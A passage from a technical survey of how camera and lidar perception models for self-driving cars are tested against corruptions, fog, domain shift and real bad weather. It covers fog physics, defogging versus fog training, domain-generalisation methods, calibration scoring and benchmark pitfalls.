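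The table gives results for four camera-only detectors. The clean score is the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The other columns show the percentage of that score each model kept, averaged over the three severities.

| Model | Clean score | Camera crash | Frame lost | Dark | Fog | Snow | Mean of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
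| DETR3D | 0.422 | 68 | 62 | 66 | 93 | 45 | 71 |
| BEVerse (smaller version) | 0.467 | 68 | 65 | 13 | 60 | 14 | 49 |
| SOLOFusion | 0.538 | 71 | 64 | 49 | 83 | 26 | 65 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 53 | 48 | 46 | 71 | 42 | 55 |

Sparse4D's clean score is 29% higher than DETR3D's, but both models average about 0.30 under corruption, so choosing between them by clean score would gain nothing in bad conditions. This is an extreme case, as Xie and colleagues found that detectors that did better on clean images usually also did better on corrupted ones. Averages can also hide severe failures. BEVerse kept 49% of its clean score overall and handled missing cameras about as well as DETR3D, but it was nearly useless in the dark.

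The result for missing cameras is an average across cameras facing different directions. On a motorway, a car can usually carry on to a safe stop without its rear camera, but it can't see obstacles ahead without its front one. A safety case would therefore need a separate score for each camera.

Adding lidar does not guarantee that the cameras can take over if the lidar fails. BEVFusion, trained on both sensors, had an mAP of 68.5%. This dropped only to 62.5% when Xie and colleagues removed the camera images, but fell to 7.9% when they kept the images and removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car. The same design trained on cameras alone reached 35.6%, so the images contained information that the combined model had not learned to use without lidar. With dark images, the combined model performed slightly worse than a lidar-only version.

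The more recent DRIVE-C degrades video rather than still images. Aher recorded ten clean clips of about four seconds each on two days in Michigan in April 2026. Applying twelve corruptions at five severities produced 600 degraded clips, each aligned pixel by pixel with its clean original. The clips have no boxes around pedestrians or cars, so calculating mAP would require labelling them first. Each clip has a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1, which a formula derives from the type and severity of the corruption. A baseline network predicted this value poorly from the video, with an overall correlation of 0.34. It followed the severity of underexposure well (0.77) but not that of sensor noise (−0.16). Even a perfect prediction would only recover the setting of the corruption program, and a developer would still have to find out at which setting a pedestrian detector stops working.

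### The fog formula

The fog in ImageNet-C comes from an algorithm that draws a random cloud texture over the photograph without using the distance to anything in it, so it doesn't hide distant objects first as real fog does. Newer driving datasets use a physical formula, known as Koschmieder's law. For each pixel,

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$J$ is the brightness in clear air, $I$ the brightness in fog, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $d$ the distance to the object. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $\beta$ sets the density of the fog. The program needs a distance for every pixel, which it can get from a simulator, a pair of cameras or another neural network.

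Now take two points at the same distance, such as a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind. The term $A(1-t)$ is identical for both, so it cancels when we subtract one brightness from the other. Their difference in fog is therefore $t$ times their difference in clear air. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which gives

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

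For a visibility of 50 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.06. At 25 metres $t = e^{-1.5} = 0.22$, so 22% of the contrast survives, and at 50 metres $t = e^{-3} = 0.05$. If the coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the wall has 120, they differ by 80 steps in clear air. In this fog they differ by 18 steps at 25 metres and by 4 at 50 metres, a difference that sensor noise can easily hide.

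The car in the first example needed 26 metres to stop from 60 km/h. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, its detector would have to recognise the pedestrian at that distance with about a fifth of the normal contrast. Visibility is a measure of how clear the air is, and a particular detector may only work at distances much shorter than 50 metres.

### What "severity 3" means

The formula also lets readers compare how different researchers grade fog. Foggy Cityscapes, an older set of street scenes with artificial fog, uses three densities. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) also uses three, but its fog is much thicker. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (Chaar and Weidl, 2026) uses four. The table shows the third level of fog in six test sets, with visibility and contrast calculated from the formula where possible.

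| Test set | Third level of fog | Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foggy Cityscapes | β = 0.02 | 150 m | 61% |
| Panwar and colleagues | β = 0.06, "dense" | 50 m | 22% |
| Chaar and Weidl | β = 0.09, "heavy" | 33 m | 11% |
| Dong and colleagues, camera images | library preset 3 plus a 30% grey layer | undefined | undefined |
| Xie and colleagues | "hard", set by thickness and smoothness | undefined | undefined |
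| DRIVE-C | 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 | undefined | undefined |

The names for fog levels also differ between studies. A β of 0.06 is "dense" fog in FogDrive but "moderate" for Chaar and Weidl, whose "light" fog is as dense as FogDrive's "moderate" fog. A supplier who promises that a detector works "up to severity 3" therefore hasn't specified the road conditions in which it works.

Researchers often choose the severity levels for statistical convenience. Xie and colleagues set theirs so that the corruptions would not destroy performance entirely, because a test that every model fails can't separate good models from bad ones. This is sensible for ranking, but it means that the strongest level reflects what detectors of the time could handle, and real fog can be denser.

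How the program draws the fog can also change the ranking. Two studies, one by Dong and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues, tested DETR3D and BEVFormer, another camera-only detector, in artificial fog on the nuScenes validation images. Each model kept 88% of its clean score in the first study's fog, but in the second study's fog DETR3D kept 93% and BEVFormer 79%. A requirement for fog would have to specify both the visibility in metres and how to produce the images.

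When the fog density is known, a score at least refers to a definite condition. On Foggy Cityscapes, the Faster R-CNN that Michaelis and colleagues tested scored 36.4 in clear air, 30.2 at 600 metres of visibility, 25.1 at 300 and 18.7 at 150. It lost almost half of its performance in fog a third as dense as FogDrive's densest. Only photographs of real fog can show whether real fog of the same density would lower the score as much.

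### Removing the fog or training on it

To make a detector work in fog, an engineer can either clean up the image first or train the detector on foggy images. FogDrive allows a direct comparison of the two methods because it contains the same simulated scenes in clear air and at three fog densities. It has about 133,000 moments of driving, half by day and half by night.

Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on clear images, where it reached an mAP of 69.2%. They then tested it on foggy images, both unprocessed and after several defogging programs had processed them. They also trained a separate detector for each fog density. The dark channel prior in the table is a 2009 method that estimates haze thickness from the darkest pixels in each part of the image.

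| Method | Light fog (165 m) | Moderate fog (100 m) | Dense fog (50 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear-weather detector | 56.1% | 45.9% | 27.2% |
| Defogging with the dark channel prior, then the clear-weather detector | 62.7% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| Detector trained at that density | 69.3% | 71.6% | 64.7% |

Defogging recovered between a third and a half of what the fog had taken, and training on fog recovered nearly all of it. The fog formula shows why defogging has a limit. Solving it for the clear image gives

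$$J = \frac{I - A(1-t)}{t}$$

At 50 metres in dense fog, $t$ is 0.05, so the program has to multiply every small difference by 20, which also multiplies sensor noise and rounding errors by 20. No program can restore a detail that the camera never recorded, but a detector trained on fog can learn to use the faint outlines that remain.

A modern defogging network, fine-tuned on FogDrive's own image pairs, produced pictures far closer to the clear originals than the 2009 method did, but the detector found no more vehicles in them. By one common measure, the older method's output was less similar to the clear originals than the foggy images were, but it strengthened the contrasts that the detector relied on. A developer who chose a defogging program by image quality could therefore get better-looking pictures with no safety benefit.

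The good results from training need some qualification, because each fog-trained detector was tested only on the fog density and formula used in its training. The test itself may explain why the score was higher in moderate fog than in clear air. The labels cover vehicles up to 100 metres away, which are still just visible at that density, while the fog hides the distracting background behind them. The dataset also has no labelled pedestrians or cyclists, who are smaller than vehicles and easier to miss.

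Fog density varies along a real road, so a car needs a detector that works across a range of densities. Panwar and colleagues tested this with two 3D detectors, one using lidar and one using cameras and lidar. Training on a mixture of densities gave the best mAP in five of six comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.8 percentage points. The exception was the detector with cameras in dense fog, which did best when all its training images had dense fog. The results only weakly favour mixed training as a default, because the researchers picked whichever saved version of a model scored best on each test, which makes such small gaps hard to trust.

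Chaar and Weidl took the opposite approach and trained a separate camera detector for each density. They added fog to real street images from Waymo's public dataset, with distances estimated by a neural network. In very heavy fog, recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, rose from 7.6% for the clear-weather detector to 23.2% for the one trained on that fog. They suggest that several specialised models may work better than one general model. However, their full results support a different reading:

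| Fog in training | Recall in clear air | Recall in very heavy fog (25 m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3% | 7.6% |
| Light | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Moderate | 30.7% | 24.2% |
| Heavy | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Very heavy | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The detector trained on light fog achieved nearly all of the gain and lost less than two points in clear air. Those trained on moderate and heavy fog beat the specialist in its own conditions. So the improvement came from training on fog at all, and matching the density exactly added nothing. Chaar and Weidl conclude that three models, for clear air, light fog and moderate fog, may be enough. They didn't train a single model on all densities together. That would be the natural alternative, and the car wouldn't have to judge the density before choosing a detector.

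The recall of 23% is very low, but the test counts objects up to 100 metres away. With $\beta = 0.12$, the difference of 80 brightness steps between the coat and the wall shrinks to a single step at 37 metres. Beyond that distance, an 8-bit image contains almost no trace of the pedestrian, and training cannot help. A car in such fog has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. Recall within that stopping distance would be the useful figure for a safety case. A detector could score far better than 23% there, or it could still miss people it should have seen.

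### Training on corrupted images without teaching the test

Augmentation means altering training images to make a model more robust. A program might darken one copy of an image, blur another and add fog to a third, while keeping the labels the same. The model then learns to give the same answer for all the copies. Augmentation costs little because nobody has to collect or label new images.

If a developer trains a network on the fog program from ImageNet-C and then tests it on the same program, a high score may only show that the network has learned to ignore that program's cloud texture. Earlier research cited by Michaelis and colleagues found that training on one type of corruption did not improve performance on others. For this reason, researchers are discouraged from training on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and must say so if they do. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for tuning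 models, including speckle noise and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

Michaelis and colleagues showed that augmentation can help even under this rule. They repainted each training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that a car kept its shape but lost its usual surface. Adding these images to the ordinary ones forces the detector to rely more on outlines. None of the 15 test corruptions appeared in training, so the detector could not have memorised them. Its mean score on Cityscapes-C nevertheless rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its score on clean images fell only from 36.4 to 36.3. On the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, its score rose from 18.7 to 26.2. The detector still lost more than half of its performance on Cityscapes-C. Dong and colleagues found only a small benefit from the augmentations they tried on 3D detectors.

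Held-out corruptions can be too easy if they resemble the ones used in training. A model trained with Gaussian blur, for example, is already well prepared for defocus blur. Leaving a whole family out of training makes the test harder and more informative, such as by training on noise and blur and testing on snow. The 15 standard corruptions have also been public since 2019, so researchers can try many training methods and publish the one that happens to score best, without training on the test images.

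Some newer methods train on corruptions openly. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, add a module to existing bird's-eye-view models that predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement. It then corrects the prediction with whatever it can still use from the current, degraded images. The researchers draw the training corruptions at random from a list and test seen and unseen types separately, which shows how well the module generalises to corruptions it wasn't trained on. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the module can't use the past to predict a car that suddenly drives into the scene, and the same applies to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If the current images are bad enough, the module may rely on a map in which the road was still empty, and an average score could hide this failure.

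A carmaker whose operational design domain includes fog should train its model on fog, because the car has to see in it. A good fog score after that training is evidence about the kind of fog used in training. To get evidence about degradations that nobody foresaw, the developer could leave one family of degradations out of training, test the retrained model on that family, and repeat this for each family. Each score would then measure performance on a condition that was new to the model, although the engineers had already thought of that condition when they wrote the list.

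## Training in one domain and testing in others

To find out how a model copes with unfamiliar places, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on others, recorded elsewhere with different cameras. Adding fog or noise to the original images doesn't test this, because they still show the same streets. Scores have risen a great deal since 2020, mostly because of better pretraining and partly because of methods designed for generalisation. This has started a dispute about whether the test streets are still new to the models.

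### From a video game to real streets

In the standard experiment, researchers train a segmentation model on rendered images from either GTA5, about 25,000 scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, or SYNTHIA, 9,400 frames from a virtual city. Rendered images take little work to label because the software can record which object each pixel belongs to. The researchers then test the model on real photographs: 500 from Cityscapes, 1,000 from BDD100K, which comes from the United States, and 2,000 from Mapillary Vistas, which covers many parts of the world. Training uses no images from these three datasets. The final score is the average of the three mIoU values.

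Schwonberg and Gottschalk compiled results from more than 40 methods. The table shows the best average for each network type after training on GTA5.

| Network | Pretraining | Best method | Average mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | CSDS | 48.0% |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | CLOUDS | 54.7% |
| MiT-B5 | ImageNet | DIDEX | 59.7% |
| Large vision transformer | DINOv2 | SoRA | 68.3% |

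CLIP and DINOv2 are vision foundation models. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images. With ResNet-101 and ImageNet pretraining, the best score rose by only 0.9 points after early 2023, while a newer network with broader pretraining added 20 points. CLOUDS and DIDEX, in the two middle rows, also use foundation models, in their case image generators that make the training images look more like photographs.

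The choice of training data also matters. Models trained on SYNTHIA reach only about 55%, even though they are tested on 16 classes instead of 19. Schwonberg and Gottschalk suggest that SYNTHIA's smaller size, unusual viewpoints and poorer rendering may explain the low score.

Models trained on real images generalise better than models trained on rendered ones. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the same model trained on different sources. Trained on the rendered dataset GTA5, it scored 61.1% on BDD100K and 70.8% on Mapillary. Trained on only 2,975 real images from Cityscapes, it scored 65.0% and 76.0%. Adding SYNTHIA and a third rendered dataset to GTA5 closed most of the gap on Mapillary (74.9%) but hardly any of it on BDD100K (61.5%), so a developer can't assume that more rendered data will help equally everywhere. Three test datasets are also far too few to support a statistical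 claim about performance in a new domain, which would take hundreds of randomly chosen domains.

### Making the model ignore style

Most older methods assume that domains differ in style, such as colour, texture and contrast, while the shapes of roads and cars stay much the same. Domain randomisation augments the training data by changing the style of each image at random, so the model can't rely on the look of one rendering engine. PASTA uses a Fourier transform to split each image into coarse and fine patterns, randomly changes their strength (the fine ones most), and turns the result back into an image. GTR borrows styles from paintings, and AdvStyle searches for the styles on which the network performs worst.

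Many of these methods copy a style with a formula called adaptive instance normalisation. A network represents an image as a set of channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at every position. If $x$ holds one channel's values for the training image and $y$ its values for the image that supplies the style, the new values are

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

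where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation over all positions. The fraction removes the old style, and the rest of the formula adds the new one.

Instance normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, separately for each image. Suppose a channel has the values 100, 120 and 140 at three positions by day, and 50, 60 and 70 at dusk. Both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the later layers receive the same input at both times of day. The method can also remove useful information, because a channel's overall level sometimes reflects what is in the scene. According to Schwonberg and Gottschalk, the IBN-Net paper found that instance normalisation helped in a network's early layers but did harm in the deeper ones. *Multi-Granularity Feature Calibration via VFM for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Li and Guo, 2025) tries to limit the damage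 by sorting the features into clusters and normalising each cluster separately.

Style also affects the correlations between channels, which remain when each channel is normalised separately. Whitening removes these correlations, but some of them help distinguish classes. Instance selective whitening therefore compares the correlations in an image with those in a recoloured copy. Correlations that change a lot probably reflect style, and the training suppresses only those.

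### When ordinary training does as well

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cast doubt on how much special methods for generalisation improve on ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training images, whichever domain they come from. The study trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight of these methods. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image classification datasets. In one, a model trained on photographs, paintings and sketches must recognise objects in cartoons. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while the special methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings.

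Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also explained why earlier papers could have reported larger gains. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate. A developer with no data from the target domain can choose them by testing on held-back images from the training domains, or by leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it. Researchers who instead pick the settings that score best on the test domain are using information that the developer of a real car wouldn't have. Doing this raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%, a larger gain than any special method produced. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

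DomainBed has no street scenes, though its creators suggested self-driving cars in different cities as a more realistic test. Its version of ordinary training also included random colour changes, a mild form of domain randomisation. In segmentation, *Set Pivot Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the older methods did help the older networks. All the models in the table were trained on GTA5, and the scores are averages over the three real datasets.

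| Method | ResNet-50 | EVA02 | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.8% | 56.2% | 61.1% |
| GTR | 35.3% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| AdvStyle | 37.4% | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| PASTA | 40.4% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
| Rein | not tested | 63.6% | 64.3% |

PASTA improved ResNet-50 by almost 13 points but barely improved the two foundation models, and the other two randomisation methods made the foundation models slightly worse. Perhaps the foundation models had already learned from pretraining what randomisation was meant to teach. Rein, which was designed for foundation models, still helped them.

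### Small modules on a frozen foundation model

A large version of DINOv2 has about 304 million parameters. If a developer trains all of them on 25,000 scenes from a video game, the model fits the game better but can lose some of what it learned from real photographs. Rein, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 and extended in *Rein++*, keeps the original parameters frozen and trains a small module between the layers.

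Each layer $L_i$ of the network produces features $f_i$, a list of $c$ numbers for every patch of the image. For each layer, Rein learns 100 tokens $T_i$, which are lists of the same length. It first measures how well each patch matches each token:

$$S_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_i\,T_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 for each patch. The module then drops the first token and its weight, so the remaining weights can add up to anything between 0 and 1. A patch that needs little correction can thus give most of its weight to the dropped token. Next, the module mixes the other tokens according to their weights, combines the mixture with the original features in a small network, and obtains a correction $\Delta f_i$. The next frozen layer receives the corrected features:

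$$f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + \Delta f_i)$$

Training changes only the tokens, the small network and the segmentation head that assigns the final classes. The module has about 3 million parameters, 1% as many as the frozen model.

Wei and colleagues compared the newer version, Rein-G, with training every parameter and with training only the segmentation head. They tested the models trained on GTA5 on the usual three datasets. For the models trained on Cityscapes, they replaced Cityscapes in the test with ACDC, which contains photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

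| Foundation model | Training data | All parameters | Head only | Rein-G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | GTA5 | 61.7% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 68.7% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| EVA02 | GTA5 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| EVA02 | Cityscapes | 69.0% | 61.3% | 67.5% |

Wei and colleagues describe Rein-G's advantage over both alternatives as consistent, but in the last row it did worse than training every parameter. Freezing seems to matter most when the training images look least like real roads. There is less harm to avoid with real training images, which a carmaker would normally have.

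The gains were also uneven across classes. When DINOv2 was fine-tuned on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes, Rein-G raised the mIoU by about five points compared with fine-tuning every parameter. Trucks, buses, motorcycles and traffic signs accounted for about 60% of that gain. A safety case that cited only the five-point average would overstate the improvement for pedestrians, whose score rose from 79.5% to 81.1%, and for riders, whose score rose from 50.3% to 52.5%.

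DomainBed's warning about choosing settings still applies. Wei and colleagues tried between 25 and 200 tokens and kept 100 because it gave the best mIoU on the Cityscapes test images, 70.7%. The worst choice scored 68.9%. Differences between laboratories can be larger. With only the head trained, DINOv2 averaged 65.6% in Wei and colleagues' experiments but 61.1% in Li and colleagues', although both teams used the same model size and head type. One known difference is that Wei and colleagues increased the test resolution for Cityscapes. The 4.5-point gap is wider than the lead of most new methods over the previous best, so rankings that combine scores from different papers are unreliable.

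Wei and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled images of the target domain help. Their best model trained on GTA5 alone scored 71.9% on Cityscapes. When they used the second half of their framework to adapt a model to unlabelled Cityscapes images, it scored 78.2%. If a carmaker knows where it will sell its cars, recording video there may help more than switching to a better generalisation method.

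### Scoring accuracy and confidence together

mIoU does not measure how confident a model is in each label. A car needs that information because its software can slow it down when confidence is low, but would not react to a confident mistake. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle et al., 2024) reports on a competition that scored accuracy and confidence together.

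Competitors could train on Cityscapes alone or on a permitted mixture of seven datasets. The organisers tested every model on six sets of images. Two sets contained real photographs, one showing bad weather and the other showing unusual objects on the road. The other four contained Cityscapes images edited to add raindrops on the lens, light flares, extra objects, or random backgrounds behind the road and pavement.

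A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence should be correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A second measure is the share of wrongly labelled pixels that pass a confidence threshold set low enough to keep 95% of the correct ones. For unknown objects, the equivalent measure is the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the unknown objects' pixels.

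The table compares four models from the winning team, all trained only on Cityscapes. DeiT III is a network pretrained on ImageNet. One model uses Mask2Former, a more complex segmentation head than the simple one in the other three.

| Model | mIoU | Calibration error | Wrong pixels kept | Ordinary pixels flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, large (winner) | 76.7% | 2.0% | 38.8% | 12.9% |
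| DINOv2, giant, with Mask2Former | 78.2% | 5.0% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| DINOv2, small | 66.5% | 2.5% | 44.3% | 20.2% |
| DeiT III, small | 44.9% | 1.7% | 54.2% | 38.6% |

The model with the best mIoU was also the best at flagging unknown objects, but its confidence separated correct pixels from wrong ones much less well than the winner's did. A developer who chose by mIoU alone would get a car that is more often confidently wrong about ordinary objects. Even for the winner, a filter that kept 95% of the correct pixels would let through 39% of the wrong ones, so its confidence alone is a weak safeguard. Good calibration isn't enough either. The model in the last row had confidence that was accurate on average, but it mislabelled far more of the scene.

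The final score is the harmonic mean of one figure for ordinary pixels and one for unknown objects, so a model that is good at only one of them scores low. For example, an entry with 66.3 and 22.5 got 33.6, well below the simple average of 44.4. The winner scored 77.9, and the next best team that trained only on Cityscapes scored 61.2. Pretraining explains much of the lead, since the two small models in the table have the same network size and the same simple head, yet DINOv2's mIoU is almost 22 points higher.

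Vu and colleagues were surprised that training on several datasets brought no improvement. The best entry trained this way scored only 62.6. However, different teams led the two tracks with different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Four of the six test sets also consist of edited Cityscapes images, which favours models trained on Cityscapes. The result therefore doesn't show that a carmaker has nothing to gain from recording in more countries.

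### Were the test streets in the pretraining data?

Foundation models have done well in these tests, but Li and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may have included the test images or very similar streets, in which case a high score might partly reflect familiarity. They don't measure the overlap, and they consider the question hard to settle because the datasets are so large and some are private.

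Smaller models provide some indirect evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that accuracy on some test domains rose as more layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks were frozen, which made the networks rely less on the new training data. Such a benchmark can therefore reward a method for preserving its pretraining, which is also what Rein is designed to do. The paper describes training from scratch as the safest way to compare methods. This would answer the scientific question but exclude the models that a carmaker would most want to use.

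Li and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that the test domain be unseen and concentrating on practical performance. If millions of web photographs of Paris help a car recognise pedestrians in Paris, the pedestrians are safer whether or not the benchmark was fair. This is a good reason to use a foundation model, but a developer still doesn't know how far to trust the score. Suppose a model reaches 70% on streets with many photographs online and 50% on streets with almost none. A benchmark made of the first kind would give a score of 70%, and a safety case for a rural mining road that relied on this score would overstate the model's performance there.

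To make sure that the pretraining data contains no copies of the test images, a developer can record new ones with the car's own cameras after pretraining has finished. The pretraining data may still contain images of similar streets, but this matters less if the car will drive on similar streets too. The developer should also test conditions that are rare in web photographs.

Pretraining data probably lacks images with heavy sensor noise. Wei and colleagues tested Rein-G and HGFormer, an earlier segmentation model, on Cityscapes images with artificial corruptions at the highest severity. In fog, Rein-G scored 79.5% and HGFormer 75.5%. With Gaussian noise, Rein-G fell to 6.2%, while HGFormer still reached 27.2%. Averaged over all 16 corruptions, the two were almost equal, at 60.0% and 59.4%. The experiment shows that a model can do well on unfamiliar streets and still fail when the sensor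 is noisy, but it can't show that missing pretraining data caused the failure.

### Another country, another camera

Segmentation only labels pixels, but driving also requires estimating how far away objects are and how much space they take up. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested how well 3D detectors transfer between countries. Their detectors used lidar rather than cameras, and they scored only car detection. They trained one detector on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe on clear days, and tested it on Waymo's data from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. The table gives average precision for clearly visible cars within 30 metres, first for the car's outline on the ground and then for the full 3D box.

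| Detector tested on Waymo's data | Outline on the ground | 3D box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on KITTI | 45.2% | 11.9% |
| Trained on KITTI, then on KITTI cars resized to the average size in Waymo's data | 84.6% | 53.3% |
| Trained on KITTI, then on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4% | 70.9% |
| Trained on Waymo's data | 90.1% | 85.3% |

The main cause was the difference in car size. The best-selling vehicle in Germany was a Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, and in the United States it was a Ford pickup, about 5 metres long. A detection counted only if its box had an intersection over union of more than 0.7 with the true box. If the detector draws a box 4 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high in the middle of a vehicle that measures 5 by 1.8 by 1.7, the overlap is 6.4/9, or 71%, for the outlines on the ground, which just passes, but only 9.6/15.3, or 63%, for the full boxes, which fails.

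Detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the local one once Wang and colleagues accepted overlaps below 0.4, so a fall from 85.3% to 11.9% doesn't mean that the detector missed most of the cars. In the example, the back of the vehicle is half a metre closer than the box indicates. That matters when parking, but on a motorway it matters much less than missing the vehicle would. A safety requirement should state separately how often the detector may miss a vehicle and how far off the edges of its boxes may be.

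The remedy requires knowing average car sizes in the target country, so it counts as adaptation, but a manufacturer could easily get these from sales or registration data before entering a new market.

Vehicle size can matter more for a camera than for lidar, because lidar measures distance directly. If a camera-based detector judged distance only by how tall a vehicle looks, and had learned from pickups 1.9 metres high, it would place a 1.5-metre-high hatchback that is 40 metres away at about 51 metres. The car using the detector would then brake too late. Real networks also use other cues, such as where the wheels touch the road.

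That cue depends on the height of the camera, which differs between a saloon and a van. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied single-camera 3D detectors in a driving simulator with the camera at several heights. They found that errors in estimated distance were a primary reason detection got worse at new heights. Some detectors learn to predict distance directly from the image, and others calculate it from the position of the ground. As the height changed, the average errors of the two types moved in opposite directions.

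Kumar and colleagues therefore built a detector that makes both estimates and averages them. If one estimate for a car 40 metres away is 36 metres and the other is 45, the average is 40.5. The method improved performance at unseen camera heights by more than 45%. The errors don't always cancel this closely, and according to *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), the method doesn't fully solve the problem. The results come from simulation, so a manufacturer that moves a camera to a new vehicle would still have to test it on that vehicle.

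### New places with new kinds of object

All the segmentation tests so far, apart from the part of BRAVO on unknown objects, use the same classes in training and testing. But a car in a new place may also meet things that its training data did not label, such as a traffic cone in a tunnel. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) test new domains and new classes together. They train on Cityscapes with labels for seven classes (road, pavement, building, vegetation, sky, person and car) and test in other domains with 19 classes and then with 58.

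The models can label new classes because they build on networks like CLIP, which represent images and words in the same form. A user supplies a list of class names, and the model measures how well each patch of the image matches each name. In a new domain these matches become noisy, so patches of road or wall may match "sky". Many models then smooth the matches by letting patches influence each other, which can spread the errors. Zhao and colleagues instead process the patches in sequence and make the influence of earlier patches fade with distance. With the larger of two networks, their method raised the original model's mIoU from 49.3% to 55.8% on 19 classes and from 50.0% to 53.2% on 58.

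Training on street scenes mattered more than having labels for the test classes. When the starting model was trained on 118,000 general photographs, with labels for 17 of the 19 test classes, it scored about 32%. When it was trained on 3,000 Cityscapes images, with labels for only seven classes, it scored 49.3%.

Models still score lower when some classes have no labels in training. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 53.1% on BDD100K and 60.0% on Mapillary. Rein-G, which used a foundation model of the same family and size but had labels for all 19 classes, scored 60.8% and 73.8%. If a developer knows that cars will encounter motorcycles, it is better to label motorcycles than to rely on the model to match the word to the object.

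The average for 58 classes is also higher than the model's scores on entirely real images. Two of the four test sets contain objects that an image generator added to street scenes, including zebras and drones, and the model scored about 62% on both. It scored 47.4% on one set of real photographs and 41.9% on the other, which shows roadworks with cones, barriers and workers. The sets have different classes, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but roadworks are the more relevant case for most cars. Someone also has to add "cone" or "worker" to the list of names before the car sets off. The car would still need a way to flag unlisted objects as unknown, as the BRAVO models had to do.

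## Whether artificial corruption predicts real bad weather

A developer can add artificial fog to thousands of photographs in an afternoon, but a model's scores on those images support a safety argument only if they predict how it performs in real fog. Researchers have tested this by running the same models on artificially degraded images and on photographs taken in bad weather.

### Photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow

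Many of these checks use the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, introduced in *ACDC* (2021). It contains 4,006 street images split almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Each image has a counterpart showing the same place in normal conditions, matched by GPS position.

Annotators first labelled whatever they could recognise in the degraded image alone. They then consulted its clear counterpart to help label the rest, which might show, for example, that an unrecognisable dark patch was road. The dataset also marks the regions that were uncertain in the degraded image, so researchers can test whether a model is less confident there.

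The table shows the mIoU of four networks on ACDC, after training on the clear images of Cityscapes or on ACDC itself.

| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | 43.7% | 65.3% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| HRNet | 35.3% | 75.0% |

HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, but it came last of the four models in bad weather until it was trained on bad-weather images. After training on both Cityscapes and ACDC, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so learning to handle bad weather did not lower its score in good weather.

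Night was the hardest condition overall, but not for every class. DeepLabv3+, trained and tested on one condition at a time, scored 68.7% mIoU in fog and 59.2% at night. For pedestrians, it scored lower in fog (53.5%) than at night (67.4%), probably because fog hides small, distant figures. A carmaker that looked only at mIoU would miss this difference.

Scores on ACDC have risen a great deal since 2021, when none of eight methods for adapting a model to its unlabelled images matched the 47.1% that a similar network reached by training on 100 labelled ones. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reported 72.9% for adaptation from Cityscapes, and *Ultra* (2026) then reached 73.0%. Because both methods rely on adaptation, these scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle unforeseen weather. Night remains the hardest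 condition. In *LiDSeg* (2026), efficient networks trained on labelled images from all four conditions scored only 55 to 56% at night.

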